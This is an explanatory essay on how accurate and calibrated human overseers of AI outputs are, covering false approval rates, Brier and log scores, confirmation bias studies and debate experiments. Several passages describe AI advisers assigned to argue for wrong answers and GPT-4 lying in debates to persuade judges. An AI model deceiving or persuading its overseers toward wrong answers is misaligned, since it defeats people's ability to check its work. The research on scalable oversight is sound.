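# How calibrated and reliable human overseers of AI outputs are

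## What human overseers do and the ways they can be wrong

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight of AI as a deliberate activity with two parts, monitoring and intervening, that aims to reduce the risks of using a system for a specific task. In one of its examples, an AI tool reads a head scan, marks suspect regions and gives a probability of bleeding. A radiologist looks at the same scan, decides that the tool is wrong, and changes the report.

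An overseer, or judge, is anyone whose verdict on an AI output helps train the system, sets its grade, or decides whether the output goes ahead. Overseers can be wrong, though people usually picture the human as right and the machine as wrong. A radiologist can miss a bleed that the AI tool also missed, or "correct" a report that had no fault in it, and Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight can itself introduce errors and biases. Researchers can measure how good human verdicts are, much as they measure the AI, but they do so less often because they normally use those verdicts as the standard for judging the AI.

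### Where the human verdict is final

Developers use human verdicts as training data. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare alternative answers to the same request, a second model learns to predict which answer the raters prefer, and the developer adjusts the main model so that its answers score well on that prediction. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the second model and adjusts the main model directly on the comparisons. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) points out that both methods depend on people judging accurately whether an output is helpful, factual and safe. Suppose a rater sees two answers to a question about a drug and picks the better written one, which gives the wrong dose. Unless another rater notices, that choice goes into the data as a correct label, and training nudges the model towards well-written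 answers with wrong doses.

Human verdicts also determine the grades that models get in evaluations. *GDPval* (2025) presents a test that OpenAI built from real work tasks in many occupations. Experts in the relevant occupation receive the request and its reference files, then rank two or more pieces of finished work without knowing which came from a person and which from a model. Each comparison takes more than an hour on average. The headline result is the share of comparisons in which the experts choose the model's work over a human professional's. Some later users of the test have replaced the experts with an AI judge to save money, but they still rely on human verdicts to check the judge. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which uses an AI judge to estimate the economic value of AI per unit of energy, checks a sample of the judge's decisions against those of human experts.

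Another task is approval in use, where a person decides whether a particular output takes effect. In Utah, the company Doctronic runs a pilot in which an AI system handles requests to renew existing prescriptions. About three months after launch, the pilot was still in its first phase, in which a licensed practitioner has to authorise every request, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reported that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug before full automation. The physicians' decisions therefore stop bad renewals now and provide evidence about whether the system can later run without physician review.

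Approving actions has become an everyday task for people who use AI agents, which carry out many steps on a user's behalf. The agent asks permission before it acts, which makes the user its overseer. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) write in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that developers can feed these interactions back into training, so a careless approval may affect the agent's later behavior as well as the action it allows.

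EU law also relies on these overseers. *Article 14* of the EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. It also aims to keep overseers aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically or too much. For remote biometric identification, it generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. These duties are not yet binding. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the EU has postponed its high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027 for one group of systems and to August 2028 for another.

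### False approvals and false rejections

A judge who can only approve or reject can make two kinds of error, approving a wrong output (a false approval) or rejecting a right one (a false rejection). The false approval rate is the share of wrong outputs that the judge approves, and the false rejection rate is the share of right outputs that the judge rejects. Much confusion about human checking comes from forgetting that the two rates have different denominators.

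Suppose a judge reviews 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong, and catches 60% of the wrong ones but also rejects 5% of the right ones. The judge approves 855 right outputs and 40 wrong ones, so about 4.5% of the approvals are mistaken. The judge rejects 60 wrong outputs and 45 right ones, so about 43% of the rejections are mistaken.

If the AI improves until only 1% of its outputs are wrong and the judge stays the same, about 89% of the judge's objections will be mistaken. Out of 1,000 outputs, the judge will on average catch 6 of the 10 wrong ones and reject 49.5 (5%) of the 990 right ones.

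| Out of 1,000 outputs | 10% wrong | 1% wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong outputs caught | 60 | 6 |
| Wrong outputs approved | 40 | 4 |
| Right outputs approved | 855 | 940.5 |
| Right outputs rejected | 45 | 49.5 |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 91.5% | 94.7% |
| Share of approved outputs that are wrong | 4.5% | 0.4% |
| Share of objections that are mistaken | 43% | 89% |
| Accuracy of approving everything unread | 90% | 99% |

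If p is the share of outputs that are wrong, c the share of wrong outputs that the judge catches and f the false rejection rate, the share of objections that are mistaken is f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + cp]. As p shrinks, false alarms come to far outnumber real catches. When only 1% of outputs are wrong, a judge who catches 60% of errors would have to cut the false rejection rate about elevenfold, from 5% to about 0.45%, to hold the share of mistaken objections at 43%.

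The accuracy rows show that a single figure can hide how well a judge catches errors. The judge's accuracy rises from 91.5% to 94.7% only because more of the outputs are right and easy to approve. Someone who approves everything without reading it scores 90% in one column and 99% in the other, so when errors are rare, that person scores higher than the judge who reads the outputs. Two judges with the same accuracy can also miss very different numbers of errors. A judge who never rejects a right output but catches only 15 of the 100 wrong ones also scores 91.5%, but leaves 85 errors among the approved outputs, compared with 40 for the first judge.

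A judge can also trade one error for the other. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes describing this with signal detection theory, which comes from psychology. The theory separates sensitivity (how well a person can tell errors from non-errors) from response bias (how readily the person reports an error on given evidence). Suppose the judge in the example gets no better at spotting errors but becomes more suspicious, and now rejects 15% of right outputs. In the simplest version of the theory, the judge would then catch about 80% of the wrong ones. Missed errors would fall by half, from 40 to 20, but overall accuracy would drop from 91.5% to 84.5%, so a manager watching only accuracy would conclude that the checking had got worse.

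How much a false approval or a false rejection matters depends on what the verdict is for. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) explains this for AI programs that check other AI programs, and the reasoning also applies to people. When the checker supplies the rewards in training, a false approval may teach the model to repeat the failure, while a false rejection can slow learning but doesn't reward failure. In a benchmark, false approvals inflate the scores of weak systems and false rejections lower the scores of good ones. The paper argues this without measuring either effect, and it notes that a popular summary statistic, the F1 score, weights the two errors equally. The errors differ more in severity in a prescription pilot, where a false rejection takes some of the patient's time and perhaps requires a video call with a doctor, but a false approval can give the patient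 the wrong drug.

### Testing a judge with known answers

A table like the one above can't be filled in from ordinary working records. When the radiologist and the tool disagree, the hospital's records don't show which of them was right. When they agree, nothing flags the case for review, even if both are wrong. Testing a judge therefore requires questions whose answers the experimenter knows and the judge does not.

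The 2026 paper *Known Good, Known Bad* describes a protocol for testing AI judgement in science. The experimenter establishes the answer independently, keeps a verified reference copy, and introduces one known change into another copy. For example, a chemist might take a calculation that colleagues have already verified and change grams to milligrams in one line. The experimenter then measures how often judges catch the error in the altered copy and how often they wrongly object to the clean one. The protocol also compares judges given neutral instructions with judges explicitly told to audit, because people look harder when warned.

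A judge can reach a correct verdict by luck or for the wrong reason. A judge who flips a coin will reject half of all flawed solutions, and a judge may reject a flawed proof because of a step that was fine. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with five sets of test material, in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the invented language Lojban. Experts checked long worked solutions and either confirmed them or, for most of the material, marked the specific mistake. A tester can therefore ask a judge both whether a solution is flawed and where the flaw is. Recchia and colleagues used the material to test AI models, but it could also be used to test human judges. They explain that such material is scarce because accurately labeling errors in long reasoning takes a lot of expensive expert time.

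In tests like these, the experimenter chooses how many of the items are wrong, and that choice affects the results. If half of the 1,000 outputs in the example were wrong, the same judge would judge 77.5% of them correctly, and only about 8% of the objections would be mistaken. Neither figure is a good guide to a workplace where one output in a hundred is wrong. The catch rate and the false rejection rate are more useful there, provided that the judge behaves the same way when errors are rare, which also needs to be tested.

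*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts two ways of checking that a company meets Article 14 of the EU AI Act. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm that the overseer has been trained and told about automation bias, and that there is a stop button. Or the auditor can have overseers monitor the system for a set period and test whether they detect its errors. The checklist is inexpensive but may reveal little about whether the oversight works. The trial tests this directly, but it is expensive and its result may not hold in another setting.

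All of this assumes that somebody knows the right answer, which gets harder to guarantee as AI improves. The assumption is clearest in a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021 and *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) turned into a research programme. The AI model sits between non-experts and experts in ability. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model, although they could not reliably do or check that work alone. The experts take no part in the attempt and afterwards judge how well it went. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) still uses this design. Its users lack the skill or attention to check a software project, and an expert compares the final document with what the user wanted.

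Sandwiching no longer works once the model is better than the experts. When an expert marks an output wrong, the experimenter cannot tell whether the model or the expert made the error. A few sources of known answers remain. A computer can verify the answers to some questions, and time will reveal the answers to others. Planted errors still partly work, because the experimenter knows what changed. But someone has to be sure that the original was sound, and planted errors may look nothing like the ones a very capable model makes by itself. Many old problems have settled solutions, but oversight matters least on those. In each case the experimenter tests the judge on one kind of material and has to guess how the judge would do on another. Mitchell and colleagues also observe that there is often no single correct answer to check against for much of what AI now writes, such as long reports or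 code.

### Four questions that get mixed up

Human judges can be reliable or unreliable in at least four senses, and knowing how reliable they are in one sense is little help in predicting how reliable they are in the others.

One is whether the judge is accurate, which comes down to the two error rates. Another is whether the judge knows when they are accurate. Imagine a judge who gets 70 of 100 verdicts right and says "70% sure" every time. The confidence matches the accuracy, so the judge has good calibration, yet the numbers give no hint about which 30 verdicts to recheck. A second judge, also right 70 times, says "95% sure" on all the right verdicts and "85% sure" on all the wrong ones. That judge is badly overconfident but has perfect discrimination, and a supervisor who rechecked everything below 90% would find every mistake. (Researchers who collect such numbers often use proper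 scoring rules, which give people a reason to state what they really believe.)

Agreement between judges proves little about whether they are right, even after a statistic such as Cohen's kappa has subtracted the matches that chance would produce. Two judges who are each right 90% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated, will give the same yes-or-no verdict in 82% of cases: 81% where both are right and 1% where both are wrong. But two doctors who learned from the same outdated textbook might agree every time and share every error. Disagreement does show that there are errors. If two judges disagree on 18% of questions that have a right answer, at least one of them is wrong each time, so their error rates must average at least 9%.

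The reference answers, which the experimenter treats as correct, can also be wrong. If a key of 100 yes-or-no answers has 5 errors, a flawless judge scores 95%, and a judge who makes only those 5 mistakes scores 100%. Humans usually write the key too. Jain and colleagues, for example, ask raters whether AI-written sentences are factually accurate, then score the raters' answers against "golden" labels from other, higher-quality human raters.

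The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which covers the Utah pilot, requires the company to report how often its software and a licensed physician agree, with separate figures for renewals the software accepted and renewals it denied. Separate figures are sensible because they distinguish the two kinds of error. But both treat the physician's judgment as correct, so they can't show whether the physician is reliable. If automation bias led the physician to accept whatever the software proposed, both agreement rates would move towards 100%, however many of the software's decisions were wrong.

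## How well judges' confidence matches their accuracy

A supervisor who wants to recheck only the doubtful verdicts needs judges whose stated confidence matches their accuracy. To test this, researchers ask judges for probabilities on questions with reference answers, then score the probabilities against those answers. They have to choose the scoring rule carefully, because a bad one rewards judges for exaggerating their confidence.

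### Scoring a stated probability

The usual measure is the Brier score. Let p be the probability a judge gives that an AI's answer is right, and let o be 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Over N answers:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better. A judge who says 90% scores 0.01 when the answer is right and 0.81 when it is wrong. Saying 50% scores 0.25 either way, so a forecaster with no skill who says 50% to everything scores 0.25, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) points out.

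The logarithmic score looks only at q, the probability that the judge gave to what turned out to be true (p if the answer was right, 1 − p if it was wrong):

Logarithmic score = (1/N) × Σ log₂ qᵢ

A perfect judge has a logarithmic score of 0, and everyone else scores below that. A judge who says 50% every time scores −1. The logarithmic score differs from the Brier score mainly in penalizing confident mistakes more heavily. If a judge's confidence in a wrong answer rises from 90% to 99%, the Brier penalty rises only from 0.81 to 0.98, but the logarithmic score doubles from −3.3 to −6.6. A judge who says 100% and is wrong scores minus infinity, so anyone using this rule has to forbid answers of 0% and 100%.

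Both rules are proper, meaning that people expect to do best by reporting what they believe. The most obvious rule lacks this property. Suppose a researcher simply gives the judge as many points as the probability placed on the truth, so that 80% on a right answer earns 0.8. A judge who believes 75% and reports r can expect

0.75r + 0.25(1 − r) = 0.25 + 0.5r

points. That keeps growing as r grows. Honest reporting earns 0.625 on average and claiming 100% earns 0.75, so a sensible judge claims certainty every time the belief is above 50%, and the researcher then "discovers" that judges are overconfident.

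Under the Brier score the same judge expects a penalty of

0.75(1 − r)² + 0.25r² = 0.1875 + (r − 0.75)²

which is smallest at r = 0.75. Claiming 100% now costs 0.25 instead of 0.1875. For the logarithmic score, the expected value is 0.75 log₂ r + 0.25 log₂(1 − r), and setting its slope to zero gives r = 0.75 again.

The incentive to report honestly is weak when the misstatement is small, though. A judge who believes 75% and says 80% loses 0.0025 on the Brier score on average, which few people would notice in their pay. Judges can also report their beliefs honestly and still be badly wrong.

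### Three judges of the same AI

A single Brier score mixes two abilities that oversight needs to keep apart, calibration and discrimination. The meteorologist Allan Murphy published a way of separating them in 1973. Sort the answers into groups by the probability the judge gave. In group k there are nₖ answers, the judge said fₖ, and a share aₖ of them were right. Let a be the share of all answers that were right. Then:

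Brier score = a(1 − a) + Σ (nₖ/N)(fₖ − aₖ)² − Σ (nₖ/N)(aₖ − a)²

The term a(1 − a) depends only on how often the AI is right, so the judge cannot affect it. The first sum is the calibration error, which measures how far the judge's stated confidence is from the hit rates. The second sum measures discrimination, the extent to which the judge has sorted the answers into groups with different hit rates. It is subtracted because greater discrimination lowers the score.

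Suppose an AI is right 75% of the time, and three judges rate how confident they are that each answer is right. Ada always says 75%. Ben always says 90%. Carla says 90% when the answer is right and 60% when it is wrong.

| | Ada | Ben | Carla |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a(1 − a) | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| plus calibration error | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.0975 |
| minus discrimination | 0 | 0 | 0.1875 |
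| Brier score | 0.1875 | 0.21 | 0.0975 |
| Logarithmic score | −0.81 | −0.94 | −0.44 |

Ada is perfectly calibrated, but her ratings don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. She could have got her score without reading the answers, just by knowing the AI's overall record. Ben's ratings don't distinguish them either, and he is also overconfident. Carla has by far the worst calibration of the three, since every answer she calls 60% likely to be right is wrong. She still has the best score, because she gives one number to all the right answers and another to all the wrong ones.

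One reason to collect probabilities is that approve-or-reject decisions can hide differences between judges. If these three had only been allowed to approve or reject, and had approved anything they thought more likely right than wrong, they would all have approved everything. Each would have had an accuracy of 75% and a false approval rate of 100%, so their decisions would not have distinguished Carla from Ben.

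Calibration also depends on both the judge and the material being judged. If the developer replaces the AI with one that is right 95% of the time and Ada still reports 75% confidence, she becomes underconfident by 20 points.

### What users think a chatbot knows

Many studies of AI report two related measures, both defined in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024). To calculate expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort answers into bands of stated confidence and average the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each band by its size. ECE is 0 for Ada, 0.15 for Ben and 0.225 for Carla. The area under the curve (AUC) measures discrimination. It is the chance that the judge gave more confidence to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. Ada and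 Ben get 0.5, the value for guessing, and Carla gets 1.

Steyvers and colleagues compared a model's own confidence with the confidence that its answers produce in readers. A language model assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text, so they measured its confidence as the probability it gave to its chosen answer. Chatbot users normally see the answer and an explanation but not this probability. In the first experiment, 122 people recruited online each saw 40 questions with the model's answer and its ordinary explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Some questions were multiple-choice items from academic and professional subjects, answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM2. Others were trivia questions answered by a version of GPT-4o.

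The models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUCs of 0.75, 0.75 and 0.78. The readers' AUCs were 0.59, 0.60 and 0.59. This means that, given one right and one wrong answer, readers would be more confident in the right one about 59 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. Their calibration error was also much larger than the models', and on the multiple-choice questions this came mainly from overconfidence. These readers were close to Ben in the example above.

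Some of that overconfidence may come from the choice of questions. The researchers picked them to cover the whole range of model confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. A user who expects a chatbot to be right most of the time would look overconfident on these questions, even if that expectation was reasonable on others. The choice of questions is a weaker explanation for the low discrimination, because a general belief that chatbots are good or bad doesn't affect which answers a user rates as more likely to be right.

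A second experiment, with 179 people, varied how long the models' explanations were and how sure they sounded. Explanations were long, short, or just a phrase such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". For GPT-3.5, the long ones had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. People were more confident after long explanations than after short ones, and least confident after the bare phrase. But longer explanations didn't make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation, and there was moderate statistical evidence of no difference.

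How sure the model sounded also strongly affected people's confidence in its answers. Steyvers and colleagues selected from their data the cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, with "I am not sure" for low confidence and "I am sure" for high confidence. In those cases, people's calibration and discrimination both improved, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not. People could better tell when to doubt the model, but they lacked the knowledge to replace its answer with a better one. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they went along with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

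The judges were lay readers who could not check anything, so the experiments mostly measure how much an answer's text reveals about whether it is correct, which was very little for the models and questions used.

### Research that made judges surer of wrong answers

One response is to give judges time and internet access, as *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) did. The study came from the same group as *FindTheFlaws*, whose reanalysis of the 2022 sandwiching data had led them to suspect that people simply answered what they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. In a preliminary experiment with 192 people, those who could question a chatbot had done no better than the chatbot alone.

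The main experiment had 106 participants, all freelancers in the United Kingdom hired for several weeks. Each answered 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban. In an example from the longer version of the paper (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), the judge chooses between two Lojban translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" that differ by one word. Experts wrote or adapted the questions so that pasting them into a search engine would not reveal the answers, and they verified the reference answers.

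The AI was gpt-4-0613, a 2023 version of GPT-4, and it got 75% of the questions right. The researchers told participants that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". For each question a participant used a slider to give the probability of each answer three times:

1. before seeing the AI's answer
2. after reading the AI's answer and its reasoning
3. after about 20 minutes of online research, without the help of other AI systems

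Half of the participants, the guided group, also received six AI-written research questions meant to help them check that answer, such as what a given Lojban word means. The others did their research unaided.

Final accuracy was 73% in the guided group and 74% in the unguided group, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19). Both figures are slightly below the 75% that a person would have scored by accepting every answer from the AI. Ten other people, who used web search but no AI, also averaged 73%, but their scores varied far more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw the AI's answers, and two scored 50% and 58%, lower than nearly all of the 106. The AI's answers seem to have made the judges' scores more similar without raising the average, though ten people are too few to settle this.

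Recchia and colleagues tracked the judges' confidence in log-odds. A probability of 75% means odds of 3 to 1, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio, so a move from 98% to 99% counts for more than a move from 50% to 51%. The odds that judges put on the correct answer roughly tripled between the first slider and the last. This doesn't by itself show that research helped, because the AI was right on three questions out of four, so anyone who moved towards its answers would mostly move towards the correct ones.

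The twelve questions that the AI got wrong are a better test. Judges' confidence in the AI's answer rose on these too, first after they read it and again after they spent 20 minutes trying to verify it. They could tell right answers from wrong ones to some degree, since over the whole process the odds they gave the AI's answer grew by about twice as large a factor when it was right as when it was wrong. The guided group moved towards the AI's wrong answers as much as the unguided group did, and moved less towards its right answers, which is the opposite of what the guidance was meant to achieve.

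Even a careful judge will sometimes become more confident in a wrong answer. Suppose a judge starts out 75% confident that the AI is right, and a search finds a contradiction in 40% of the cases where the AI is wrong and never where it is right. A judge who searches and finds nothing should go up to about 83%, even if the answer is wrong. But a judge who finds a contradiction should drop to zero, so average confidence in the wrong answers should fall from 75% to 50%. However poor the search, people who give its results their proper weight will on average become less sure of wrong answers, or at least no more sure. These judges became more sure, so they must have given what they found too much weight in the AI's favor.

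Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek, notice and favor information that fits an existing belief. The participants' written reasons support this explanation. One person, who had become more confident in a wrong answer, wrote of finding "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be correct. Several participants seem to have treated a failure to find a contradiction as strong support for the AI's answer, though 20 minutes on evidence law may not be enough for a layperson to find one.

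I don't think the experiment can rule out a second explanation, which is that the problems the AI got wrong may be ones where the online material is itself misleading. A person who reads such material in good faith will also grow surer of the wrong answer, even without any attachment to what the AI said. Telling these explanations apart would take a large group that researched the same twelve problems without seeing the AI's answer. The quality of the AI's guidance is a further complication, because experts judged that only 39% of its suggested research questions on those problems were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer, and only 55% of the ones it had marked as high priority.

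Participants became surer of wrong answers even when they could earn a bonus for correct ones. The first 67 participants earned a flat $17.50 per question, and the remaining 39 also got $15 for each question they answered correctly. The bonus rewarded people for ending up on the right side of 50% but gave them no reason to report their exact confidence, so it was not a proper scoring rule. Among those on the flat fee, the guided group was slightly less accurate than the unguided one (72% against 74%). There was no such gap among those who could earn the bonus.

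The result is also limited in other ways. The judges were laypeople, whereas a surgeon reading an answer about surgery can know enough to suspect a wrong claim before searching for anything. Each question had only two possible answers, so rejecting one meant choosing the other, and no answer could be mostly right but contain a serious mistake, as the reports and code that people check in practice can. The model is also old. Current models make fewer errors on questions like these, which gives judges better grounds for trusting them but less practice at catching errors, and the errors may also be of a different kind. Whether judges would do better or worse with current models is unknown. Recchia and colleagues warn that the strong bias they saw may not carry over to expert judges or to better methods of oversight.

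### One adviser or two

One such method is debate, in which two advisers argue for opposite answers and the judge decides between them. The idea, which dates from 2018, is that a false claim is hard to get away with when a well-informed opponent can expose it. Researchers running debate experiments were also the first to score human judges of AI-style advice with a proper scoring rule.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) gave judges hard reading-comprehension questions about science-fiction stories that only the advisers could read. In debate, two advisers each defended a different answer and could show the judge short verified quotations. In the comparison condition, known as consultancy, the judge questioned a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Most advisers were people, many from New York University's debating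 team, standing in for a future AI that argues well.

After every round the judge gave a probability for each answer and decided whether to go on. The score was

log₂(probability given to the correct answer) − 0.05 × (number of times the judge chose to continue)

so judges had a reason to be honest and a small reason to be brief. Their screen showed what they would score under either outcome. The researchers paid them by the hour whatever they scored, and used the scores for a leaderboard.

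| | One adviser | Two opposed advisers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human advisers: accuracy | 74% | 84% |
| Human advisers: calibration error (ECE) | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Human advisers: average score | −1.24 | −0.89 |
| GPT-4 advisers: accuracy | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4 advisers: calibration error (ECE) | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4 advisers: average score | −1.16 | −1.20 |

Debate made judges more accurate and better calibrated when the advisers were human, but it made no real difference with GPT-4, apparently because GPT-4 argued poorly in 2023. It repeated quotations, failed to answer its opponent, and lied so clumsily that judges did better when it was arguing for the wrong answer.

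Judges' average scores are worse than their accuracy would suggest. A judge who said 50% at the start and stopped would score −1, and Michael and colleagues observe that the average judge would have done better that way in every condition except human debate. The penalty for continuing lowers the averages by at most about 0.2. Without it, judges with a single human adviser still did no better than if they had always said 50%, although they were right 74% of the time. Always saying 74% would have averaged −0.83. Their confident errors must have cancelled out everything they gained by being right. Even in human debate, where judges were right 84% of the time, they averaged about −0.75 at best without the penalty, and always saying 84% would have scored −0.63.

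The calibration curves also show that judges in all four conditions were overconfident when they reported at least 90% confidence. In human debate, verdicts given with at least 95% confidence were right 88% of the time, compared with 84% for all verdicts, so a supervisor who trusted only the near-certain verdicts would have gained little accuracy. Below 90% confidence, judges were underconfident in debate and overconfident with a single human adviser.

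Filtering by confidence worked better a year later in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), which kept the stories and the verified quotations but used AI advisers throughout, chiefly GPT-4 Turbo. For each argument the system generated 16 candidates and a second model picked the most persuasive. In the final test, 21 trained judges gave 953 verdicts as probabilities between 5% and 95%. They were right 78% of the time with one adviser and 88% with two. In debates without questions from the judge, dropping every verdict below 75% confidence left 65% of the questions, and judges were right on 94% of those. That implies an accuracy of roughly 77% on the dropped questions, so the judges' confidence was a useful guide to which verdicts were more likely to be wrong. The judges were also underconfident, whereas those of the year before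 were nearly certain. The 95% cap may have contributed, since judges could not report a higher confidence even when it was justified.

Khan and colleagues conclude from lower Brier scores that debate makes judges better calibrated, but the scores alone don't show this, because they also fall when accuracy rises. A judge who is right 88% of the time and always says 88% is perfectly calibrated, and so is one who is right 78% of the time and always says 78%, but their Brier scores are 0.106 and 0.172. Judges in debate were right more often, so their scores would have fallen even if their calibration had stayed the same. The ECE figures from Michael and colleagues are better evidence, because they measure calibration separately from accuracy.

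The mistaken verdicts make it fairly clear why hearing from a single adviser should make a judge's confidence less reliable. Khan and colleagues found that in 74% of the mistaken verdicts given after a single adviser, the judge had failed to get the decisive evidence out of an adviser who was arguing for the wrong answer. The judge sees a coherent case and no contrary quotation, and can't tell whether none exists or the adviser is withholding it. An opponent who has read the story can supply the missing quotation. The researchers' freelancers had much the same problem with the Lojban and law questions, where finding no objection felt like confirmation.

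Later work with AI advisers fits this. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19. Judges with mainstream views who started wrong and stayed wrong still became more confident, by 20.0% after a single adviser and 9.9% after a debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used a much stronger adviser, Claude Opus 4.5, and about half of its judges began with a false belief about the topic. Judges' accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after a debate but did not change significantly after a single adviser (51% before, 49% after). After a debate, high-confidence verdicts were more reliable than the rest. But 58% is far below the 88% that Khan's judges reached, most likely because these debaters had no source text from which to show verified quotations.

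In all of these comparisons, the researchers assigned a single adviser to one answer or the other, so blind trust is right only half of the time. A real AI mostly gives people its best answer, as in the experiment with law, surgery and Lojban, which makes blind trust harder to beat. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges using an oversight method had done better than blind trust when the adviser was a frontier model giving its best answer.

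### Paying people for honest probabilities

Few studies score human judges of AI outputs with a proper scoring rule, and this has changed little in 2026. Carro and colleagues, for example, asked judges to rate their confidence from 0 ("not at all confident") to 100 ("extremely confident"). Researchers can use such ratings to test whether more confident judges are more often right, but not whether judges are calibrated, because a rating of 70 doesn't mean a 70% chance of being right. A judge guessing between two answers has a 50% chance of being right but could reasonably enter 0.

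The closest recent study with proper scoring is *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), in which 300 novices judged the probability that pictures of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. They first practised with feedback, then saw an AI's prediction after each judgment, and finally took a test without feedback or AI predictions. Their chance of a $4 bonus depended on their Brier score in the test.

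At the start, participants were right about 70% of the time, and their stated probabilities were far too extreme. When they said 95%, the cell was a blast only about 70% of the time, according to a fitted curve relating stated probabilities to actual frequencies. All participants saw predictions from the same AI, which was right 94% of the time, but in different forms. One group saw only labels, and another saw probabilities that matched the AI's accuracy and were therefore mostly close to 0% or 100%. Calibration did not improve in either group, even though the bonus depended on it. A third group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious for a system that accurate. This group's calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.041, and by the fitted curve, when they said 95%, the cell was now a blast about 83% of the time.

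The third group's improvement was nearly all in calibration. Its discrimination rose slightly, but not clearly more than that of the other groups, so its members had mainly learned to state lower confidence. The experiment had no unpaid group, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the bonus. Still, two of the three groups stayed badly overconfident under a proper scoring rule, which agrees with earlier research cited in the paper that neither such rules nor feedback on outcomes improves calibration. Paying raters by Brier score would remove a reason to exaggerate their confidence, but developers would probably still get exaggerated ratings from people who believe them.

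People are not overconfident in everything. *GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025) describes trivia matches between human teams and language models, in which a moderator read out clues from hard to easy and a team could interrupt at any time. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong early guess could lose 5, so teams had to judge how likely they were to be right. The models, among them GPT-4 and GPT-4o, were more accurate overall, but they more often interrupted early with a wrong answer, and the humans were generally better calibrated. These were experienced players answering from their own knowledge, in a game where they had lost points for overconfidence many times before. Someone who grades an AI's answer about evidence law has none of those advantages, and in most such jobs never learns which verdicts were wrong.

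## What agreement between expert judges shows and what it hides

In the experiments on confidence, researchers could score each judge against known answers, but often the right answer isn't known. When an AI writes a proof in ordinary mathematical prose, for example, an expert usually has to read it to find out whether it holds. The usual check on that expert is a second one, and if the two work separately and reach the same verdict, people tend to conclude that the verdict is right.

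Mathematical proofs are a good test of that conclusion. A proof either works or it doesn't, so taste matters less than in grading essays. Since 2025, several groups have also had experts grade large numbers of AI-written proofs, with a second expert regrading some of them.

### Agreement and chance

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two judges give the same verdict. Two judges who read nothing will still agree on some items by chance. If each approves 95% of items at random, both will approve 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the items and both will reject 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, so they will agree on 90.5%.

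Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, subtracts this chance agreement:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each judge kept the same approval rate but approved items at random. For the judges who approve 95% at random, both terms are 0.905 and kappa is 0. If two other judges agree on 90.4% of items and each approves 43%, chance agreement is 0.43² + 0.57², or about 0.510, and kappa is (0.904 − 0.510) / (1 − 0.510), or about 0.80. The raw agreement is almost the same in both cases, but only the second pair's judgments depended on the items.

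Kappa has a drawback of its own, which is that it depends on the mix of items as well as on the judges. Take two judges who are each right 95% of the time, on right and wrong items alike, and whose mistakes are unrelated. They agree on 90.5% of items whatever the mix, but their kappa varies widely:

| How the two judges reach their verdicts | Agreement | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each approves 95% of items at random | 90.5% | 0 |
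| Each is right 95% of the time; 99% of items are right | 90.5% | 0.14 |
| Each is right 95% of the time; 95% of items are right | 90.5% | 0.45 |
| Each is right 95% of the time; 50% of items are right | 90.5% | 0.81 |

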